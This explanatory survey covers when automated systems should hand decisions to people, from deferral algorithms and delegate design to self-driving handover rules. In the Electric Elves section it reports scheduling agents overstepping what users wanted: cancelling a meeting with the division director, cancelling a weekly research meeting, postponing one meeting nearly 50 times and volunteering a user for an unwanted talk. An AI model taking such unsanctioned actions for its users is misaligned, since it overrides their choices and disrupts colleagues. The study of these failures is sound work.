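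People without medical training can add information too. In another of the paper's tests, volunteers guessed from photographs whether teams had solved an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of volunteers. But within every set of photographs that the algorithm could not tell apart, the volunteers' guesses helped to predict success.

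In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the bleeding patients and sorted them into seven such groups. Taking account of the doctors' decisions reduced the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 on 724 patients set aside for testing, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The doctors' decisions were still correlated with risk within the groups, so the researchers examined rules for when to use the doctors' judgment. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the choice to the doctor, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules.

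One rule automatically admits patients with a predicted risk of at least 90% and leaves everyone else to the doctor. It automates 7.6% of decisions but changes none of them, because the doctors had admitted all of these patients too. Another rule leaves only one of the seven groups to the doctor and automates 86% of decisions. It lowers the share of healthy patients admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%, but it catches only 97.4% of bad outcomes. Because guidelines call for at least 99%, Alur and colleagues caution that this rule may be unsuitable for real use. They also compared all the rules on the same past patients, so the rules that looked best would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

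The second rule calls the doctors for the group in which they had added the most information, so it takes their abilities into account, unlike a rule that escalates whenever the algorithm's prediction is uncertain.

Designers can also train the algorithm and the transfer condition together, an approach known as learning to defer. The training loss counts the algorithm's error on each case it keeps, and the expert's error plus any penalty for consulting on each case it passes on. Training therefore favors accuracy on the cases the algorithm will keep, even if it gets worse at the ones the expert will handle.

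### Designing a machine that people will delegate to

The same trade-off appears when the person starts in control and decides what to delegate to the machine. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a machine that acts without review once someone has delegated a decision to it. The person and the machine each sort decisions into categories by what they can observe, and neither can see the other's categories. For each of her categories, the person delegates if the machine's average loss there is lower than hers.

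In their main example, each side has four categories and all 16 combinations are equally likely. Suppose the machine is a shopping agent. Its user knows what type of purchase she wants, the agent knows the state of the market, and the table shows the right price to pay:

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
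| Purchase C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Purchase D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the squared difference between the price paid and the right price. The user knows only the row, so she minimizes her average loss by paying the row's average right price. That is 40 for purchase C, which is always right, and 12 for each of the others, with an average loss of 272.

If the designer wants the agent to be as accurate as possible on its own, the agent should pay the average of each column, which is 14, 12, 40 or 10. Its average loss over all purchases is 202. The user will delegate everything except purchase C, where the agent does badly and she makes no mistakes. Together, their average loss is 54.5.

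Since the agent never handles purchase C, those prices only distort its averages. Without them, the column averages are about 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0. The user still delegates purchases A, B and D, and the average loss for the pair falls to about 5.3. The two designs compare as follows:

| Design | Average loss alone | Average loss with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate alone | 202 | 54.5 |
| Best delegate | 268 | 5.3 |

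The better delegate is less accurate alone because it would do very badly on purchase C, but the user handles those purchases herself. Greenwood and colleagues show that the gap between the two designs can be arbitrarily large. The agent can't observe the type of purchase, but it can infer from the user's decision to delegate that it isn't purchase C. Tong's warehouse operator could make the same kind of inference from a robot's request for review.

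To find the best delegate, a designer has to choose which of the person's categories it should serve. The categories can't be assessed one at a time, because adding one changes the best action in each column and therefore the loss in all the others. Four categories give 16 possible sets, but a person who observes ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 categories, which give 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

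The problem can be solved efficiently if the right action is the sum of one part that depends on what the person sees and another that depends on what the machine sees, provided the two vary independently. It is also manageable if either side observes only a few features that the other does not.

A designer could instead release an agent, observe which decisions people use it for, retrain it on those decisions and repeat. In the shopping example, this produces the best delegate after one round of retraining. In another of the paper's examples, it ends with an agent that does nearly the opposite of what the best delegate would do. The results were close to optimal in simulations with many features, but those simulations used simple linear relationships.

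The model assumes that people know how well the machine performs in each category and delegate accordingly. Real users may distrust the machine or rely on it too much. Greenwood and colleagues add that if the machine instead delegates to the person, their results apply to how the person should be trained. An operator would then practise mainly on the cases the planner hands over, rather than on a representative sample of all its work.

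### The case for deferring by default

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects AI preemptionism, the view that the output of an algorithm proven more accurate than experts should replace the user's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. The main argument for this view is the algorithm's track record. If it is more reliable than its user, any compromise between the two will tend to lower accuracy.

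Suppose an algorithm answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 questions in every 100, and the algorithm will be right on 18 of those and the doctor on 8. If she sides with the algorithm at random half the time, she will get 13 of the 26 right, compared with 18 if she always defers. She can do better than always deferring only if she can tell some of her 8 cases from the other 18.

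Lange objects that a good track record can make users assume that an algorithm has already considered what they know, when it may not have had access to that information. Many systems also give no reasons for their answers. A doctor who defers to such a system instead of reasoning for herself is left without reasons for the decision, and will find the system's mistakes harder to notice.

Lange's alternative is to treat the system's output as a strong reason among others. In practice, users should still defer unless at least one of four conditions applies:

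- The question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is still deference by default, so the disagreement is over the exceptions. The last condition, which describes the broken leg, is the hardest to apply. A bail judge can nearly always point to something about a defendant that the algorithm did not consider, yet most judges' overrides were no better than chance. Refusing all such exceptions would also be a mistake, because the emergency doctors did have information that their score lacked. A hospital or court could let people override the system, record the reason for each override, and stop allowing overrides for the kinds of reasons that turn out not to improve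 decisions.

Lange also argues that weighing the system's answer against their own reasons helps users keep their expertise. If so, doctors benefit somewhat from forming an opinion even on patients whom the algorithm handles well. Bainbridge's account of operators who lose their skills through disuse supports this, but the time doctors spend forming these opinions counts against consulting them.

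### From single predictions to plans

All these methods deal with single predictions or choices, but each of a planner's actions affects what happens next. Alur and colleagues limit their methods to cases where the prediction does not influence the outcome. When an operator takes over a delivery plan, nobody sees how the original plan would have turned out. Swapping her decision into a similar plan doesn't help, because the later steps would have been different.

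Matching is also harder for a planner. The bleeding score has nine inputs, and many patients share the same values. A planner's inputs may include everything that has happened since the task began, so two situations will rarely be alike. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not extend naturally to large numbers of inputs.

An evaluator can still treat part of the problem as prediction. Before anyone intervenes, operators could say whether they expect the current plan to fail, and the evaluator could then run the plan unchanged in a simulator. The evaluator could match plans that the planner rates as equally risky and apply the swap test to the operators' forecasts. If the forecasts still predict failure among the matched plans, the operators know something that the planner's risk estimate leaves out. They may still be unable to produce a better plan, so that ability needs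 a separate test.

The simulator would have to include whatever the operators know about, or their warnings would look like false alarms. Evaluators would also need to repeat the test periodically, using some situations that the planner normally handles alone. Otherwise they would have no recent operator forecasts for those situations and could not tell whether the transfer condition was still sending the right situations to a person.

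## Office scheduling agents and the cost of waiting for an answer

Judges and emergency doctors have to decide the cases in front of them, but a planner that hands a decision to someone busy elsewhere may get no answer, and the harm from delay grows as the planner waits. The basic cost rule treats that harm as a single number. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute found in 2000 that this was too simple, after giving each member of a research group a software assistant.

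The project was called Electric Elves, and ten people used it heavily from June to December 2000. Each had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which ran day and night and exchanged messages with the other Fridays. According to a retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), the designers set out to study coordination among agents and had not anticipated the question of how much each agent should decide alone.

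Friday made four kinds of decision: whether its user would be on time for a meeting, whether she was willing to take on an open task such as giving a talk, when to close the auction that assigned the task, and what to order for lunch. Meeting decisions were the hardest and most frequent. If a user seemed to be running late, Friday could tell the other attendees that she was coming or that she wasn't, postpone the meeting, cancel it, or ask her.

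Friday could track a user's location through a GPS device attached to her handheld computer, but her location didn't show whether she intended to come to a meeting. She could also judge the meeting's importance better than Friday could. In the auctions, the head of the group might prefer a particular speaker for a reason that didn't appear in anyone's bid. Users could easily state these facts, but Friday could not keep interrupting them to ask.

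### The version that learned when to ask

At first, Friday learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. A standard program then built two decision trees, which are sets of branching questions about those facts. One tree chose the action and the other determined whether Friday should ask first.

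Early tests went well. But when Friday had learned to ask the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore had Friday decide for itself if the user did not reply within five minutes.

Scerri and colleagues report several mistakes the agents made when everyone used this version around the clock. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when a time-out forced it to choose. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's agent volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give, also after a time-out.

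The time limit caused trouble because Friday made the decision itself if the user had not answered within five minutes. It asked in cases where it had learned not to decide alone, and after the wait it had no more information than before. Deciding anyway is a reasonable fallback when the agent's decision is nearly as good as the user's, but a poor one when a mistake means cancelling the wrong meeting. The 50 postponements happened for a different reason, because Friday considered each delay separately and ignored the total nuisance to everyone else.

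### Planning for an answer that may not come

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that the agent follows until somebody makes the decision. For example, Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting if she hasn't replied after five minutes, ask again, and decide for itself if she still hasn't replied by a set time. Postponing the meeting does not settle whether she will attend. It allows more time for that decision but has a downside.

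To compare strategies, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision is likely to be, how long the user may take to reply, and what the wait costs the others. Let Q<sub>u</sub> be the expected value of the user's decision and Q<sub>a</sub> that of the agent's. Let W(t) be the total cost of having waited until time t. The user's response time is a random variable with probability density P(t), and S(T) is the chance that she has not replied by time T. If the agent asks and then decides for itself at time T, the expected utility is

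EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q<sub>u</sub> − W(t)] dt + S(T)[Q<sub>a</sub> − W(T)].

The integral covers every moment at which she might reply, and the last term covers the case where she doesn't reply in time.

Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to reply at their workstations and an hour when contacted on a handheld computer. They assumed that a user's chance of replying in the next minute stayed the same however long the agent had waited, and that the cost of waiting rose exponentially.

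To see how this works, take the five-minute average and some invented values: the user's decision is worth 40, the agent's is worth 10, and W(t) = e^(0.3t) − 1, with t in minutes from the start of the meeting. The wait then costs about 3.5 after five minutes, 19 after ten and 402 after twenty. The formula becomes

EU(T) = 43 − 30e^(−0.2T) − 3e^(0.1T).

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 10.0 |
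| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | 27.0 |
| Ask, then decide after 10 minutes | 30.8 |
| Ask, then decide after 20 minutes | 20.3 |
| Ask, then decide after 30 minutes | −17.3 |

A ten-minute limit on waiting for the user's reply is very close to optimal. A reply would improve the decision by 30 and arrives at a rate of 0.2 per minute, so the expected gain from another minute of waiting is about 6. The cost of waiting rises by less than 6 a minute for the first ten minutes and by more than 6 a minute after that. If it rose by a steady 3 a minute, the agent should wait until the user replies, because the expected gain from each extra minute would always exceed the added cost.

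Suppose that the agent can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, which lowers utility by 5, and that nobody minds waiting until the new start time. If the agent asks the user, postpones after five minutes without a reply, and decides for itself ten minutes after the new start time, the expected utility rises to 35.8. Postponing at once is slightly worse, at 34.5, because the user will often reply within five minutes and make the delay unnecessary. Fifty such delays would lower utility by 250, far more than any decision in the example is worth.

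If the user takes an hour to reply on average, asking alone is hardly worthwhile. The best time limit is then under two minutes and improves on deciding at once by only 0.2, a gain that interrupting her could easily cancel out. Scerri and colleagues found that, in general, postponing is most useful when the user's chance of replying is neither very high nor very low. The extra time makes little difference if she replies quickly anyway or rarely replies at all.

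They also proved that no strategy is best in every situation, and that every number of postponements is optimal in at least one. In randomly generated problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control about 70% of the time. When waiting did very little harm, the agent's best strategy was to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there.

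### How Friday chose a strategy

Users move around, so a strategy that suits someone at her desk may be wrong ten minutes later. Friday therefore used a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a multi-step decision problem. It lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on earlier states. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state.

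For each meeting, Friday's process had 2,800 states, defined by factors such as the user's location, the time relative to the meeting and whether she had replied. Its actions included asking, waiting, postponing and announcing whether she would attend. The value iteration algorithm finds the best policy by starting with the immediate reward in each state and repeatedly adding the expected value of the best next step. One such policy asks the user, waits if she doesn't reply, and later postpones the meeting by 15 minutes if she has reached a particular location without answering. The designers penalized each further postponement more heavily and effectively banned a fourth.

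The chosen strategies varied with the circumstances. For a small meeting with the user in her office, Scerri and colleagues calculated a value of 14.8 if Friday decided alone, 41.9 if it asked and later decided for itself, and −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely. When the user was away from the department and the meeting was a large one where she would only listen, asking first and deciding alone both had a value of 14.6.

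When the designers increased the cost of keeping colleagues waiting, the number of states in which Friday asked rose at first and then fell. Friday asked less at low costs because its own mistakes did little harm, and less at high costs because it could not risk a slow reply, so it decided for itself despite its poor judgement. The basic cost rule favours a handover when more is at stake only if the cost of delay stays the same, but for meetings the stakes and the cost of delay rise together.

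Users could also overrule this reasoning in advance. Some barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required Friday to ask them whenever they were in their office at the time of a meeting, because they knew they would always answer. Friday then found the best policy that respected these constraints. Scerri and colleagues proved that the algorithm identifies when an agent can be certain of avoiding every forbidden action, although the proof relies on the agent's model of which events can follow which. Together, the ten constraints that users had written ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the process. Few people would write that many rules, but even one rule about lunchtime could replace many examples.

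### Seven months of use

The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and for most users the agent made at least half of those changes without asking. After the switch to Markov decision processes, the agents repeated none of the learned version's serious mistakes. Their remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members now sent very few emails about late meetings.

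Friday replaced email with auctions for choosing the speaker at weekly talks, with agents bidding on behalf of their users. The agents chose the speaker in five of seven auctions, and people chose in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a visitor's first trip to the group. The auctions were so alike that three lines of code could replace the whole decision process with a fixed strategy of asking the head of the group and then deciding. In three past auctions, this strategy would have closed the bidding within a few hours of the closing time set by the full process.

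The system also led some users to come to meetings a minute or two early so that their agent would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting. Others disliked having their location on a web page.

This is good evidence that planning for users not to answer prevents serious failures, but it can't show how often Friday chose correctly. Some of the users were researchers who had built the agents, and there was no comparison group working without agents. The study also didn't count missed or needless handovers. Scerri and colleagues say that users' feedback was too subjective to establish whether the decisions were optimal. Their model allowed for users not replying, but it assumed that any reply was correct. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe later tried transfer-of-control strategies with many drones and few people in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (2004).

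### Making sure that whoever has control can use it

When Friday got no answer, it could always make some decision, even a bad one, but a robot may face a task that it cannot do at all. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate alone under some conditions but may need a person's help to reach its goal. The person may be better at seeing what is going on, able to do something the machine can't, such as climb stairs, or more skilled.

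Many machines need this kind of help without planning for it. A robot vacuum cleaner that doesn't know its owner can carry it upstairs won't include the upper floor in its plans. Zilberstein contrasts such machines with ones that take into account what people might do and how uncertain their help is. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, by Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, had already shown how to produce a plan that specifies when a robot should request a supervisor's attention or transfer control, and what it should do in between.

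A system that depends on people has to stay safe until they respond. Zilberstein calls a state "live" if the system can still reach its goal, with help if necessary, and a "dead end" if it can't. A Mars rover that stops, charges its battery and waits for instructions is in a live state. If its battery runs flat and it can't recharge, it has reached a dead end. He calls a system "strong" if it plans for human help and always stays safe, provided that the operator doesn't neglect it forever. To stay safe, it may have to refuse an operator's action that leads to a dead end, or do something harmless to gain time. He proposes that planners put staying in a live state first and minimizing the cost of reaching the goal second.

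*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) models handovers between a person and a car that can drive itself only on some roads. Each state of its Markov decision process includes where the car is and who is in control. For each location s, the set ψ(s) lists who can drive there. On well-mapped roads the set contains both the person and the car, and on other roads it contains only the person. A state with location s and driver a is live only if a belongs to ψ(s). A plan is strong if it guarantees that the car never enters a road under the control of a driver who can't drive there.

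The car can't just assign control to the person, because she may be distracted. Wray and colleagues therefore model the transfer as a smaller problem within the larger one. The car sends increasingly insistent messages, uses sensors to estimate whether she is paying attention, and can stop trying to transfer control and pull over. Since the sensors are noisy, this part is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner can't see the state directly and has to act on probabilities about it. Solving it gives the probability that a transfer will succeed in a given situation, which the route planner uses to compare roads.

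Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes by a route whose last stretch the car can't drive itself, or 25 minutes by a route it can drive all the way. If the driver fails to take over in time, the car pulls over and loses 15 minutes. With an 80% chance that she takes over, the short route takes 23 minutes on average, so it is the better choice. If the chance is below two-thirds, the long route is better. A planner that chose the route first and considered the handover only on arrival would always take the short one. If there were nowhere to pull over before the difficult stretch, a strong plan would not use the short route unless the transfer was certain to succeed, however much time it saved.

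Wray and colleagues showed that the combined planner meets their requirements and tested it on road data from ten cities. The Recorder (2016), a Massachusetts newspaper, reported that they also used a driving simulator. The guarantee assumes that the car can always abandon a transfer safely and that the person can drive everywhere, since ψ(s) always includes her. Both assumptions can fail on a real road. In the model, her attention affects whether she accepts control, but not how well she then drives.

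### Learning from approvals and overrides

Wray and colleagues assume that the designer knows which roads the car can handle. In many settings, nobody knows this until the machine has been working for a while. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a planner that works out from its operator's reactions how much it should do alone. It chooses both an action and one of four levels of autonomy:

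- With no autonomy, the operator performs the action.
- With verified autonomy, the planner needs the operator's approval before it acts.
- With supervised autonomy, the planner acts while the operator watches and can override it.
- With unsupervised autonomy, no person is involved.

The designer sets which levels the planner may use in each situation, with stricter limits where a failure would do more harm. The planner then records each approval, refusal and override and uses these records to estimate how the operator will react next time. It looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, which includes the operator's effort. Suppose giving approval takes her 4 units of effort, while supervising takes 1, plus another 10 if she has to override. If the cost of refused requests is small enough to ignore, supervision takes less effort on average as long as she overrides fewer than 30% of attempts.

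A planner can find this out only by trying the new level, which could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore use "gated exploration", in which the planner must get the operator's permission before it uses a level that isn't currently allowed. It is more likely to propose neighbouring levels that it expects to have a low cost.

They define the system's competence in a situation as the level of autonomy that would have the lowest cost if the planner had an exact model of the operator's reactions. They prove that the planner will eventually settle on this level in every situation, whatever its initial estimates of her reactions. With enough feedback in every situation, those estimates converge on the true frequencies, so further feedback no longer changes the planner's choices. Because the planner always has some chance of trying a neighbouring level, it will eventually reach the best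 one, provided that she would permit every level on the way.

The result holds only if the planner keeps encountering every situation and the operator's reactions follow a fixed pattern with rare inconsistencies. It gives no upper limit on how long learning takes. "Competence" here describes the planner and operator together. If an operator wrongly believes that a robot can't cross a road, she will refuse permission and the robot will settle on asking her to handle the crossing. An operator who approves too readily could presumably cause the opposite error, unless the planner's own model of the road included the danger.

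The planner may also lack the concepts to understand the operator's answers. Basich and colleagues imagine a robot that can push doors open but not pull them, and can't tell the two types apart. An operator who correctly approves only the "push" doors will seem to be answering at random, and the robot will go on relying on her for both types. More feedback won't help until someone gives the robot a way to distinguish the doors.

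They tested the approach on a simulated robot that delivers packages around a campus. It had to use road crossings whose visibility it could not judge, and doors whose colours meant different things in different buildings. When the robot repeated a single delivery, its use of the four levels changed as follows:

| Delivery | Operator acts | Robot needs approval | Operator supervises | Robot acts alone |
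|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

After 150 deliveries and about 275 pieces of feedback, the robot was using the lowest-cost level in nearly all the states its route could reach. Across all states, the figure was about 90%, because the robot no longer visited most of them. When each task was random, it took about 450 deliveries and 375 pieces of feedback to get close to 100% across all states. Practising one route therefore lets the robot learn that route quickly, but leaves it less prepared for a new one.

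In another simulation, a car learned to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. At first it needed approval before pulling out. Stopping in the oncoming lane to wait for an answer was unsafe, so there the designers replaced approval with supervision and relied on the operator to override the car if necessary. After fewer than 60 pieces of feedback, the car made the whole manoeuvre alone and had found the most efficient level of autonomy in almost 90% of states.

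Judging by these numbers, learning need not burden the operator much, since all the feedback comes from help she was already giving. However, Basich and colleagues left experiments with people to future work and did not model how long an operator takes to respond, which had been the main difficulty in Electric Elves.

### When operators differ

Costen and colleagues criticised this approach for assuming a single operator who is perfectly consistent and safe and whose performance never varies, as Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) summarise the objection in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*. That slightly overstates the case, because the 2020 proof allows for occasional inconsistency. But the proof does treat the operator's behaviour as fixed, and real operators get tired, go off shift and differ in skill.

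Mahmud and colleagues accept the criticism and add the operators' condition to the planner's state. The state can include whether each operator is busy, alert or tired, as well as the weather, connection quality and how many other machines need help. The planner estimates how these will change, so it can plan to need help when a suitable person is likely to be free. They report that the new model keeps the earlier convergence guarantee.

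In their example, a robot can cross ice to reach a destination worth 100, or cross ordinary ground to reach a nearer one worth 10. It must avoid falling into the water beside the ice. An expert operator can steer it across safely, but an apprentice can't, and each is on duty half the time. The 2020 planner treats them as a single operator who succeeds on ice about half the time, so it never attempts the crossing. The new planner crosses when the expert is on duty and goes to the nearer destination otherwise, for an average reward of 55 instead of 10, before subtracting the cost of the expert's time. The expert steers only where the ice makes it necessary. Under Costen and colleagues' own model, which plans for each party separately and then combines the plans, she has to take over earlier than necessary.

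This solution works only if the planner has data on who is on duty and what condition they are in. Mahmud and colleagues assume it can observe this fully, whereas Costen and colleagues assume it never observes an operator's condition directly. A staff rota can supply the operator's name and level of training. Tiredness and distraction are harder to detect, and a planner would have to infer them, much as Friday used a person's location to predict whether she would make it to a meeting.

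## Automated cars that must warn the driver in time

Some cars drive themselves under certain conditions and let the driver look away until the car alerts her to take over. She may be reading or playing a game when the alert comes, and she has only seconds to respond. In 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, classed this as Level 3 automation. The agency expected the driver to be available for occasional control, but with "sufficiently comfortable transition time". The designer therefore has to work out which situations the car can't handle and make sure the car detects them early enough to warn the driver.

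### Working out when to warn

Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, turned the regulator's definition into a mathematical problem. Their design has an automatic controller, which drives, and an advisory controller, which tells the driver when to take over. They set four requirements:

- The decision to alert the driver depends only on what the car has already observed, without predictions.
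- The car alerts her only when necessary, and at the lowest possible cost.
- Each alert comes at least T steps before the car could reach an unsafe state, where T is the time she needs to respond.
- The car drives correctly until the alert and for T − 1 steps after it.

Their method builds on reactive synthesis, in which software constructs a controller from rules about what must always or eventually happen. The software treats driving as a game between the car and everything around it. Other traffic moves, the car responds, and the car wins if it never breaks a rule. A winning strategy for the car is a controller that needs no driver. Often no such strategy exists, because the game allows other traffic to be as obstructive as possible. The software can then compute a counterstrategy, a way for other traffic to force the car to break a rule.

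Li and colleagues use the counterstrategy to decide where the alerts should go:

1. Draw a graph of every situation that can arise while other traffic follows the counterstrategy, with an arrow for each move.
2. Mark the failures. These are situations where the car has no legal move left, or where traffic can forever prevent it from doing something it must eventually do.
3. Exclude any alert that would come fewer than T steps before a failure.
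4. Give each remaining arrow a cost, and find the cheapest set of arrows whose removal would cut every path from the start to a failure.
5. Build a controller that is correct as long as traffic makes none of the moves in that set, and a monitor that alerts the driver as soon as traffic makes one.

The fourth step is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms can solve. A move that leads straight to a failure costs 1. Any other move costs

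w × n / m,

where n is the number of steps from the current situation to the nearest failure, m is the number of moves open to other traffic, and w is a penalty that the designer sets low enough to keep the cost below 1. The cost rises with n because an early alert leaves the driver in control for longer. It falls with m because Li and colleagues assume that traffic moves at random, so any one move is less likely when there are many.

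The main example is a two-lane road divided into squares, with squares 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in one lane and 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 beside them in the other. Car A drives itself and has to keep car B in sight. A is on square 4, B is just ahead on 6, and a third car, C, is on 1. In each step, A and C can advance up to two squares and B only one. If B moves to 8 and C to 5 while A is on 4 or 6, C can cut in behind B on the next step and block A's view.

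With T = 1, the algorithm alerts A's driver if the other cars make any of three opening moves. One is the move just described. In the other two, B stays on 6 while C advances to 3 or 5. After either of those, traffic would need at least one more move to reach the dangerous position, so some of these alerts will be needless.

Needless alerts become more common when the driver needs more time. Suppose, in an invented variant, that C must make three particular moves in a row to trap A. C chooses at random from three possible moves, then from four, then from two, and any wrong move ends the danger. With w = 0.5, the possible alerts compare as follows:

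| The car alerts the driver when C makes its | Steps of warning | Cost of the alert | Alerts that precede a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 3 | 0.50 | 1 in 8 |
| Second move | 2 | 0.25 | 1 in 2 |
| Third move | 1 | 1.00 | All |

If the driver needs one or two steps of warning, the best choice is to alert her on the second move, and half the alerts are needless. If she needs three steps, the car has to alert her on the first move, and seven in eight alerts are needless.

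Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm produces either a fully automatic controller or one that meets all four requirements. They ran it on driving examples but did not test it with drivers. The proof assumes a correct model of how traffic can move and a T long enough for the person at the wheel. They cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, but those are for people who are already driving.

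A more serious gap is that the design has no fallback if the driver doesn't respond. It keeps the car safe for T − 1 steps after the alert and then assumes that the driver has taken over. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a general problem with controllers that software builds to work under an assumption, which is that they may do anything once the assumption fails. For example, a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes might stop serving all of them when the 100th arrives. In Li and colleagues' design, an alert means that an assumption about traffic has just failed, so if the driver hasn't taken over after the T − 1 steps, the controller could do anything, including something unsafe.

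Li and colleagues also oppose letting the car override the driver, because designers can't fully model the car's surroundings. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) allows overrides in a related design that includes a learned model of the driver. The controller first gives her a hint to reassess the situation, and can brake for her if the hazard grows.

### Looking further ahead

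An alert that waits for other traffic to make a dangerous move can come late. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the car instead use an AI planner to simulate where its own decisions will lead. The planner has a simplified model of the world, with features such as the car's position and speed and actions such as accelerating or changing lanes. A second component checks the simulated future against descriptions of dangerous situations and rates how critical it is by the number and severity of those it finds.

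If the simulation reaches a situation that the car can't handle reliably, the planner looks for an alternative. For example, a car behind a truck with an unsecured load might be able to change lanes and avoid the handover. If there is none, the car can announce the handover early and explain why. This could reduce both needless and late handovers, but only for dangers that the model includes. Li and colleagues' method also depends on a model, but it considers every move that the model allows other traffic to make, however unlikely.

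The 2020 paper describes a concept and a planned experiment but reports no results. The researchers then ran a driving-simulator study, described in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021). That study did not test the planner either, because the researchers scripted the warnings in advance to imitate a car with a planner.

In the study, 23 people aged 21 to 29 played a number game on a tablet while the simulated car drove towards a construction zone. Fifteen seconds before the zone, a beep signalled them to take over. Each person tried four versions: the beep alone, a general warning 15 seconds before the beep, an explanation just after the beep, and a warning with an explanation 15 seconds before the beep. Participants preferred advance notice and spoken explanations to the beep alone. This is useful evidence about what drivers like, although only two participants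 had ever used driver-assistance systems.

It is unclear how often a real planner could give 30 seconds' notice. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. A map can show a construction zone at that distance, but nobody can reliably predict 30 seconds ahead that another driver will swerve. The study's scenarios combined both kinds of hazard, placing an erratic driver or a hazardous truck close to the construction zone. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar two-stage approach to people supervising drones, with a general alert first and a more informative request afterwards.

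### What the law requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation's term for a handover is a "transition demand". The system must issue one in several circumstances:

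- **Planned events:** The car is approaching something it knew about in advance, such as its motorway exit.
- **Unplanned events:** The car detects something like roadworks, bad weather, an emergency vehicle, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck.
- **Failures:** A fault prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements.
- **An unavailable driver:** She leaves her seat for more than a second, unbuckles her seat belt or stops showing signs of being available.
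- **Driver input:** She presses a pedal or uses the indicator firmly enough to rule out an accident.

The car has to keep driving during the transition. If the driver does not respond, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which is its fallback. The main time limits are:

| Event | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The car makes the demand more insistent | At most 4 seconds after it begins |
| The car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre | At least 10 seconds after the demand begins |
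| The car warns a driver who shows no signs of being available | At most 30 seconds after the last sufficient signs |
| The car turns that warning into a transition demand | At most 15 seconds after the warning begins |

After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once, without waiting the ten-second minimum. For a planned event, such as an exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and then needs 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the manoeuvre's normal braking limit. Unless it slows down first, it must therefore alert the driver at least 524 metres before the exit.

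The car checks whether the driver is available by looking for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. It must treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds. If she falls asleep just after showing two kinds, the car could take 30 seconds to detect that she is unavailable, warn her for another 15 and then wait ten more before it begins to stop. It would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds at 130 km/h. The system is still driving during this delay, so the delay is mainly dangerous if the system meets something it can't handle.

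A minimum risk manoeuvre stops the car with its hazard lights on, unless the driver takes over first. The United Nations rules require the car to stop where the risk is lowest, which might be the hard shoulder or, if it can't get there, its own lane. The car may not set off again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until she restarts the engine.

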